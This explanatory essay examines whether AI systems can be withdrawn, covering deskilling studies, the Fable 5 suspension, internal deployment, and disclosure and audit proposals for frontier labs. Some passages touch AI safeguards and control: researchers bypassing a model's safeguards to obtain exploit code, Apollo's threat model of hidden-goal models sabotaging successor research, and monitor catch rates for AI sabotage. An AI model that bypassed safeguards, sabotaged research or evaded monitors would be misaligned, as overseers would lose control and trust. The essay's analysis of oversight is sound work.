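Withdrawing an AI system means switching it off and carrying on with an older one, or with none, rather than changing supplier. Three obstacles can make this impossible in practice. If other people hold copies of the system, its maker cannot recall them. If a hospital or a power grid depends on the system, stopping it may do more harm than leaving it on. Fallback capacity, meaning the people, skills and equipment that could do the work without the system, may also be insufficient.

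David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that stay cheap to correct, because he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. Fallback capacity is a useful indicator because observers can measure it without forecasting what will go wrong.

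The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) why fallback capacity tends to disappear. Designers automate a task because they consider human operators unreliable, but they still expect an operator to take over when the machine fails. By then the operator is out of practice, and the situation is probably unusual and needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators rarely get to practise.

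### Copies that nobody can recall

When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, it gave up the ability to withdraw the model. Suppose 1,000 organisations download a model and each independently has a 99% chance of deleting it on request. The chance that all of them delete it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. The organisations whose actions prompted the request are also likely to be among those that refuse.

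A government can still reduce the use of an open-weight model. The largest ones need expensive servers, so most users reach them through hosting companies, which a court can order to stop serving them. If ten hosts handle 90% of the use, ten orders would remove most of it. The other 10% would continue, and it would grow as chips became cheaper. Useful indicators are the share of use that passes through identifiable hosts and the cost of the cheapest machine that can run the model. The number of downloads is less informative, because anyone with one copy can make more.

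For users the same property is an advantage, since no supplier can switch off an open-weight model that runs on their own machines.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Closed models are much easier to recall. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access. According to Fortune (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

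Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

The suspension of Fable 5 after a US government directive was a natural experiment, in which an outside event removes something that researchers could not ethically or practically remove themselves. It showed that a company can withdraw a frontier model worldwide within hours. It is much weaker evidence about dependence, because customers had used the model for only three days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, but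 few of them can have reorganised their work around it in that time.

They could also switch to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, or to competitors' models such as GPT-5.5, all of which stayed available. The software company Cosmic sent its customers' automated workflows to Opus 4.8. Users of Mythos 5 lost more, because it was meant for work that other models' safeguards might block. SoftwareSeni's *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access* reports that these users included the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which had gained access to Anthropic's restricted programme only 11 days earlier. But BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026) reports that security experts were telling operators of industrial equipment that they did not need Mythos.

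The substitute, Claude Opus 4.8, also had faults. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records 42 minutes of them on June 17. Anthropic reported a second incident a few hours later, a third that afternoon and another on June 19. It gave no cause. Extra traffic from Fable 5's users may have contributed, but Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) describes a similar 43-minute fault on June 6, before Fable 5 was released. Anthropic would have to publish the number of requests per hour alongside the error rate to settle whether the extra traffic was responsible.

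Withdrawing the model may have removed little of the capability that worried the government. Anthropic says every model it tested could reproduce the exploit in the Amazon report, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic stood to benefit from this finding. If it is right, the government's order would have had to cover much of the industry to achieve its purpose, and Opus 4.8 would then not have been available as a substitute.

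The return did not restore the earlier situation, either. Anthropic added a stricter filter that sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and it admitted that the filter blocks harmless programming work more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints about restricted coding and censored answers to basic biology questions. Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* warned that rerouted workflows would stay on Opus 4.8 until customers switched them back, so some effects of a temporary withdrawal may have lasted only because nobody changed a setting.

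A less dramatic event that June could reveal more about dependence. On June 15, Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 after about a year of customer use. According to Claude Marketplaces (2026), requests to them would then return errors, with no automatic fallback. The volume of requests still arriving after the cut-off, as a share of the previous month's, would show how many customers had failed to prepare. Every developer that retires models has this figure and could publish it with little effort.

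### When stopping does harm

Outages show what happens when people lose a system they have relied on for years. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while other large American airlines recovered sooner. In England many doctors' surgeries went back to paper notes and handwritten prescriptions. The harm depended more on how quickly each organisation could recover than on how quickly CrowdStrike withdrew the update.

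Most outages are shorter than a withdrawal could be. A fault at Amazon Web Services in October 2025 disrupted banks, messaging apps and government services for about 15 hours, and ChatGPT had a partial outage of more than ten hours that June. People can get through outages this short by postponing work, but they can't do that when a withdrawal lasts for months. A good record in outages is therefore weak evidence that an organisation could cope with a long withdrawal.

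Withdrawing an AI system can also do harm even when people still have all the skills to work without it. Swedish researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported breast screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. At those rates, screening without AI would find about 140 fewer cancers per 100,000 women, although the trial did not measure how many of the extra detections saved lives.

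Staffing decisions can make withdrawal even harder. If a screening programme cut its radiologists' hours by 44% to match the reduced workload and then lost the AI, it could give two readings to only 56% of the women, or roughly one reading to all of them. The programme could probably still manage a one-day drill, since radiologists could work late and catch up afterwards.

The time needed to restore manual work also affects whether anyone would want to withdraw a faulty system. Suppose the system does 2 units of harm a day, while stopping it does 10 units a day until staff can take over. If they need R days, stopping does 10R units of harm in total, and leaving the system on for T days does 2T. Stopping therefore does less harm only over a period longer than 5R days. If R is 30, that period is 150 days. If R is 300, it is more than four years, and a minister who faces an election in two years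 has reason to leave a harmful system running.

### Do people lose the skills?

The best-known evidence on AI and lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious tissue on the screen, and the doctors then used it on some days but not on others. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

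Other changes at the time could explain some of this. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to examine people on their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The second group of patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which could strongly affect how much they found.

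In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. The doctors may have lost skill and the AI made up for only part of the loss, or there may have been fewer adenomas to find. Advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed in number per examination.

Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a quicker measure that needs no laboratory test.

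| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI's removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after removal differed significantly from those before. For the experienced doctors, the interval extends down to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a moderate loss. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at a Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the other rooms did not decline over three years, but Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may improve over such a long period anyway, which could hide a loss.

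The Norwegian and Polish results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill may fade once the AI is withdrawn. The Norwegian design is closer to an actual withdrawal. Sánchez's October 2026 review relies only on the Polish study for evidence of lost skill and concludes that nobody has established how large or lasting such effects are.

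Aviation has a longer history of automation, and there some skills have faded more than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and turned off parts of its automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position and recognising instrument failures. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 pilots fly a precision approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice mattered more than total experience. Years of service are therefore a poor measure of whether an employee could take over today.

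These studies cover only people who learned to do the work without AI, but staff who have used AI since their first day of training will soon be most of the workforce.

### Two models of a point of no return

Some theorists think that lost skill could pass a threshold beyond which it becomes very hard to recover. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model human capability H and the share of work delegated to AI, D, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Capability changes at the rate

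dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

The first part describes learning, at speed α. People learn only from the tasks they still do, and they learn slowly if they have little skill to build on. The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets them start learning again even if they have no skill left. The second part describes forgetting, which increases with delegation and has speed β. In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own and when others are delegating too.

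Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people with AI of different strengths.

| AI capability (K) | Human capability in the long run (H) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

The drop is steepest near 0.85, though this threshold ranges from about 0.82 to 0.92 under other settings. The name comes from an ecological paradox in which a richer food supply destabilises predator and prey populations.

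The threshold comes from the equations and the simulation, and nobody has observed it. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and call it a hypothesis. They estimated the rates of forgetting from data, but these are also uncertain. For medicine, they chose the forgetting rate, β, that reproduces the Polish study's 21% relative fall over 12 weeks, which is 0.02 a week. Fitting one adjustable number to one observation guarantees a perfect fit. For aviation, they treated a 38% failure rate among pilots as a 38% loss of skill. The model also closely fits school mathematics scores from 15 countries, but it uses internet access to represent delegation, and many other things changed in schools between 2003 and 2022.

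Park and colleagues' claim that a society which delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover needs particular care. If people stop using AI altogether, D is 0 and the equation has an exact solution. Reaching H = 0.8 then takes about 5.9/α from H = 0 and about 1.8/α from H = 0.4. Recovery from H = 0 therefore takes a little over three times as long, but the loss is far from irreversible.

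The estimate that recovery would take centuries depends on the value of α. The school scores gave a value of 0.013, and if that is an annual rate, recovery from zero takes about 460 years. But a profession that can bring a beginner to 0.8 in five years has an α of about 1.2, roughly 90 times higher. The 460-year figure is plausible only if the people who could teach the profession are gone too. The number of people still qualified to train others is therefore worth tracking separately from the number who can do the work.

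The model's remedy is also weaker than it sounds. With K at 0.9, making people work without AI one day in five leaves capability at 0.31, compared with 0.16 if nothing is done. That is 92% more, but getting above half would take two days in five.

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar of MIT define the threshold as a level of public knowledge rather than of AI capability. They assume that people who study a problem for their own purposes also add to public knowledge, as when a programmer posts the solution to a rare bug. Good AI advice gives people less reason to study, so public knowledge shrinks. This makes studying less rewarding, and below the threshold, studying and public knowledge decline together. In this model, moderately accurate AI leaves people better off, but very accurate AI can leave them worse off.

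Withdrawing an AI system can come too late to undo its effects. Suppose public knowledge starts at 100, a fifth of it goes out of date each year, and people add 20 a year, which keeps it steady. AI then reduces what they add to 8 a year, and people stop studying altogether once public knowledge is below 50. After eight years it is just above 50, and withdrawing the AI would let it recover. A year later it is 48, and withdrawing the AI no longer helps because nobody is studying.

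The level of 50 is an assumption here, and the researchers' own model has a tipping point because of their assumptions about why people learn. Real-world evidence, such as declining activity on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, is only suggestive, because people might contribute less to one site even if they knew as much as before. The researchers also use the model to suggest ways to reduce the danger, including mandatory training and good public archives. Their more drastic proposal, a temporary ban on AI agents followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy, would be hard to justify in medicine on present evidence.

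Nobody knows where either model's threshold is, so a government cannot use either one to work out how much time it has left. The models are more useful for deciding what to measure, namely how much work people still do unaided and whether they are still adding to shared knowledge.

### Measuring fallback capacity

Four measures would show whether an organisation could manage without its AI system.

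| Measure | How to obtain it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to restore service by hand | Switch the system off and time the return to an agreed standard | Staff who know the date can prepare |
| Share of staff who have practised recently | Log the cases each person completed without AI in the past three months | People may practise on easy cases |
| Results of switch-off drills | Compare errors, delays and backlog with a normal day | A short drill hides exhaustion and growing backlogs |
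| Tested contracts for replacement | Send real work to the replacement at full volume | The supplier may have promised the same capacity to others |

The danger in the last row is easy to overlook. If 100 hospitals each have a contract with the same backup supplier, and it can take on only ten of them, every hospital will still pass its own test. But if a government withdrew a widely used model, all 100 would need the supplier in the same week, and it could not serve them all. A regulator should therefore add up the commitments each backup supplier has made and compare the total with its capacity.

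Staff numbers can be just as misleading. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to process 10,000 claims a day and employs 200 people who each used to process 20 a day by hand. If all of them could still do so, they could handle 4,000 claims a day, or 40% of the work. If only 80 have practised recently enough to start at once, they could handle 1,600, or 16%. That may still be enough if 1,000 of the claims are urgent and the rest can wait a few weeks. The office therefore needs to decide in advance which claims it would process first.

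Fallback capacity can shrink for years without anyone noticing. If an organisation loses 10% of its skilled staff each year and trains no replacements, about 35% (0.9¹⁰) remain after ten years. If the workload also grows by 5% a year, the remaining staff can cover only 21% of it. Suppose the minimum safe level is 60% of the original staff. Even with a constant workload, the organisation falls below that level late in the fifth year. If it needs a year to find the money and three years to train people, it faces Collingridge's dilemma, because it has to act before the end of the first year, when it still has more than 90% of its skilled staff and manual work looks secure.

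A few successful drills do not prove that the fallback is reliable. After 12 drills without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 22% at the usual 95% confidence level. Unannounced drills are more informative but also more dangerous. A hospital could therefore begin with one ward, keep the AI running out of the staff's sight, and let a supervisor step in if the staff miss something serious.

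Maintaining fallback capacity also costs money and can sometimes lead to deaths. When radiologists read mammograms without AI to stay in practice, they are more likely to miss a cancer. Practising on old images with known outcomes avoids the risk to patients but takes up working time. Societies have also given up many skills with little regret, such as calculating with logarithm tables. Fallback capacity is easiest to justify where a long interruption would be dangerous and retraining would take years, as in air traffic control or running a power grid. An organisation that uses a chatbot to draft marketing copy can reasonably let the old skills go.

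## Can outsiders see what the most advanced systems can do?

People can withdraw or replace an AI system only if they know it exists. Some of the most capable systems run for months without public release, visible only to staff at the company that built them. This use inside the company is called internal deployment. Developers have always tested models before selling them, but they now also use unreleased models for work, especially to write code and run experiments for the next model. Rankings such as the Epoch Capabilities Index cover released models, so they miss any progress developers have made since their last release.

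Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that developers have a growing incentive to keep their best models for their own research, because a model that speeds up research can widen its owner's lead. Apollo saw two main dangers. A model with hidden goals could sabotage work on its successor or gain resources while nobody outside the company was checking. A company whose research had become largely automatic could also build up great power before its government noticed. Most safety checks at the time applied to public release, so Apollo recommended extending them to internal use and informing selected government bodies. Apollo based its case mainly on incentives because outsiders had little data on what companies did internally.

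### How unreleased models distort the measured gap

Suppose the leading developer reaches a given level of capability G months before a follower does. The leader uses each model internally for h₁ months before releasing it, and the follower does so for h₂ months. Someone who compares release dates will find that

measured lag = G + h₂ − h₁.

If the leader is seven months ahead but waits five months to release its models, and the follower waits one, the measured lag is only three months. If both wait equally long, the measured lag is correct but out of date. If the leader extends internal use before release from two months to five, the gap appears to shrink by three months even though the real lead is unchanged.

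The highest score on the Epoch index rose by about 1.6 points a month between August 2025 and November 2026. At that pace, if developers use a new model internally for three months before releasing it, the best released model will trail the best internal one by about five points, which is more than half of the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on March 14, 2023. ChatGPT launched between those dates on an older model, so people who judged OpenAI by it that winter were looking at the previous generation. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release a model that good at mathematics for many months. GPT-5, released less than three weeks later, was a different model, and outsiders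 knew about the stronger one only because OpenAI chose to announce it.

### What developers could publish

Public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, as Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself*. Measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies, and there are several proposals for what that evidence should be.

Training compute is the easiest measure to define, and regulators already use it to decide which developers the rules cover. It measures the rough scale of a training run but not how well the developer used the compute. For example, a Moonshot model matched xAI's Grok 4 with a small fraction of the compute.

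How a company divides its compute between research and customers is more informative, because a company that moves chips from paying customers to its own research probably expects faster progress. But research's share can fall even as research compute grows. If a developer triples its total compute in a year and cuts research's share from 64% to 40%, its research compute still grows to almost 1.9 times what it was.

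Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes tracking how compute is divided, how much AI research AI performs, and how well people oversee the company's AI agents. Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, so the figure could rise only because a new model rates more generously.

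The share of work that AI leads is also a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. If that 26% took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, research would run only 1.35 times as fast. AI may also help with the work that people still lead, and the 26% doesn't include that help.

Figures on oversight also call for caution. A monitoring system that checked 95% of agents' actions but recognised only half of the harmful ones it checked would catch 47.5% of all harmful actions. The catch rate matters more than the coverage, and a developer can estimate it by planting harmful actions, just as planted errors are used to test human reviewers.

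OpenAI has proposed publishing how well its base models predict text. A base model is one that has finished its main training on text but has not yet learned to follow instructions or use tools. The usual score is perplexity. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N).

A model that always gives the right token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and lower scores are better. The score takes little compute to calculate, reveals little about training methods and is available before anyone uses the model, so it could give an early warning.

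Comparing perplexity between companies needs care because each divides text into tokens differently. Suppose model A splits 1,000 characters into 250 tokens and has a perplexity of 8, while model B splits them into 200 tokens and has a perplexity of 10. A needs 250 × log₂ 8 = 750 bits to encode the text and B needs 200 × log₂ 10 = 664, so B predicts the text better despite its worse perplexity. Bits per character, measured on text that no developer has seen, would be a fairer comparison. It would still miss the effects of later training, which accounts for much of what recent models can do as agents.

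*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation GovAI, proposes 14 metrics. The last column of the table below gives one way each group of metrics can mislead.

| Type of evidence | Metrics | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on AI research tasks; comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams on such tasks; tests of whether monitors catch an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misbehaviour; compute needed to reach a fixed score | Models may have seen the tasks in training, or may recognise a test |
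| Staff surveys | Productivity gains; AI's role in high-stakes decisions | People misjudge how much AI helps them |
| Operating records | Researchers' use of time; defects in AI-generated work; attempts by AI to subvert research | Defects and attempts that nobody detects are not counted |
| Company data | Number and performance of researchers; uses of compute; compute's share of research spending; actions AI may take with or without approval | Layoffs or chip prices can change the figures |

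Chan and colleagues want people to read the metrics together. For instance, a rise in AI's role in major decisions would be more worrying if defects in its work were also rising. For sensitive figures, they suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly combined into industry-wide totals. Such totals would protect trade secrets but could hide whether one company is far ahead, which is what matters for concentration. If AI leads 80% of research at one company and 10% at each of four others of the same size, the average is 24%.

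### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside examination so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

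*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and that the evaluators neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. The evaluators did learn when each model had become available to most Anthropic employees, which let them place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They based this partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

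| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so the second row is a better guide to how much is unknown. The lower figure in the third row may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. It may also mean that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. All the estimates are above 1, so they support some acceleration much more firmly than they support a doubling.

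The team confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, so an observer who tracked only training compute would have missed the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If the causes add together, Anthropic would have progressed 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI, instead of twice as fast. In informal polls, employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but much of that gain can disappear when experiments are delayed by a shortage of chips or produce nothing useful.

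The finding may not extend to work that is hard to specify or grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers described early signs that AI could soon do so, and the evaluators found no shortage of compute or data holding progress back.

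Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. It described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions, say where redactions mattered and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

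The visit also let the evaluators compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in the public version of its August risk report that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered that more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two seemed plausible. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

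In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned of this possibility when the review came out on November 5, 113 days after July 15. That delay is longer than the 93-day gap between Moonshot's best model and the closed frontier in December.

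There had been a similar disagreement in May, when METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. The report relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence. An outside reviewer can therefore find mistakes that the public would miss, even when the company's conclusion is right.

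In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that auditors can do much with current knowledge, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. AI evaluators often have to invent their tests, whereas financial auditors can apply agreed accounting rules. Other researchers can improve these tests only if they can see the evidence.

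### Verified compute disclosures

How a company divides its compute is easier to audit than a model's intentions. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors check the reports. This is meant to make a slowdown possible, since each company would want proof that the others had slowed too.

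*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could report its use of compute. The company would log every job with its owner, chip type and running time, then convert all chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI and human reviewers would separate research that improves capabilities from everything else. An auditor would check the result, and the company would publish it, perhaps every two weeks. In one hypothetical example, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to customers, 2% to customer use that feeds back into training, 4% to safeguards and 4% to other research, while 7% is idle.

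According to Lifland, a company can cheat in two basic ways. It can mislead auditors about what the machines they can see are doing, or it can use machines they don't know about. The second is hard to rule out from public data. Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 spans a range of about 875,000 H100-equivalents, so outsiders would not have noticed a hidden cluster of 100,000. A company could also use another company's model for research, and that work would not show up in its own logs.

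Honest classification is also difficult because much safety research makes models more capable. Dean and Larsen suggest that a company publish descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects it has classified as not improving capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If projects using 10% of the compute in this category were misclassified, and readers could always recognize them, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one. At 2%, the chance would be 45%.

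Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. If that means 6% of all compute, the error would matter little when capabilities research takes 64% of compute. But capabilities research takes only 20% in their example of a slowdown, so its true share could be almost a third higher than reported. The disclosures would also not show how capable the models were, since better methods can produce more progress from the same compute.

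### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use, and a report on each new frontier model when they deploy it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use. The public does not see these summaries. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

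Under SB 53, developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Dean and Larsen propose putting compute disclosures into the SB 53 frameworks first and later moving them to a channel with greater liability, such as financial reports.

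The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and document the compute used for training. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But most of these duties apply only to models on the European market, and the act exempts research done before a model reaches that market. A developer that used a model only for its own research could therefore remain largely outside the rules.

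Neither law makes developers tell the public when they start using a model internally or how it scores at that point. Voluntary access has gone further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access like that of employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also supported the idea. But a company can end such an arrangement, which gives the evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

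### What employees can tell outsiders

Outsiders also learn about AI companies informally from the people who work there. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, an Associated Press article, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

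The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and which rules applied. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if the recipient is a safety evaluator. But even a justified dismissal may lead other employees who are unsure what they can share to give evaluators only the approved answer. A fall in the number of warnings from staff could then mean either fewer problems or more fear of reporting them.

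SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to California's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. It does not include outside evaluators among these recipients. A developer and an evaluator could fill this gap with an agreement that states what employees may tell the evaluator without permission. The evaluator could also report how many employee interviews it held without a manager present.

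### Would disclosure speed up the race?

Anthropic says it keeps some information private because it could help malicious actors and because it is commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. This is a serious argument even for people who distrust Anthropic, because if a published training method let a follower cut its lag from six months to four, the leader would have two fewer months in which it could safely pause.

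The argument is much stronger for methods than for results. A description of how AI agents improve a training process could save a rival months of work, but knowing how many months Anthropic has used a model internally would save it very little. Results can still help rivals, since proof that something works can persuade them to invest in it. But Anthropic already gave them that encouragement when it allowed the publication of METR's headline finding of a doubling.

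A company that chooses its own redactions can also remove evidence that is merely embarrassing. A second evaluator could reduce this problem without revealing anything to competitors by examining the redacted evidence separately and publishing whether it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic already works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. Publishing sensitive figures after a delay would also help, but a six-month delay uses up six months of lead time, and if progress is twice as fast as before, those six months contain as much progress as a year did earlier.

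## Can the figures be trusted when those in power produce them?

An AI company that edits the evidence about its own models is in the same position as governments, which have long produced most of the statistics people use to judge them. Governments can manipulate those statistics in four ways.

| Kind of manipulation | Example | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False numbers | Reporting a third of actual inflation | An independent measurement of the same thing |
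| Convenient definitions | Adopting a flattering definition, or keeping an outdated one | Recalculating the series under both definitions |
| Discontinued series | Ending a survey after bad results | A missing entry in the publication calendar |
| Pressure on statisticians | Dismissing the head of the agency | Dismissals, resignations and vacancies |

Pressure on statisticians is often visible before any published number is wrong, so it can serve as an early warning.

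### Gaming and falsifying

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, concerns indicators that people use as targets. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote the original wording, in which a regularity in the data tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The regularity may be real, but Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that it depends on the institutions in place when the data were collected. For example, careful officials may overrule an AI system more often than careless ones. If managers pay a bonus for each override, careless officials will overrule the system at random, and the override rate will no longer indicate care.

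The psychologist Donald Campbell stated a related law in an essay reprinted in 2011. It holds that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. Some American police departments were judged by the share of crimes they solved, and officers could falsely raise that figure by not recording complaints. Soviet factories judged by the weight of their output reported it correctly but gamed the target by making only their heaviest products, such as the largest nails.

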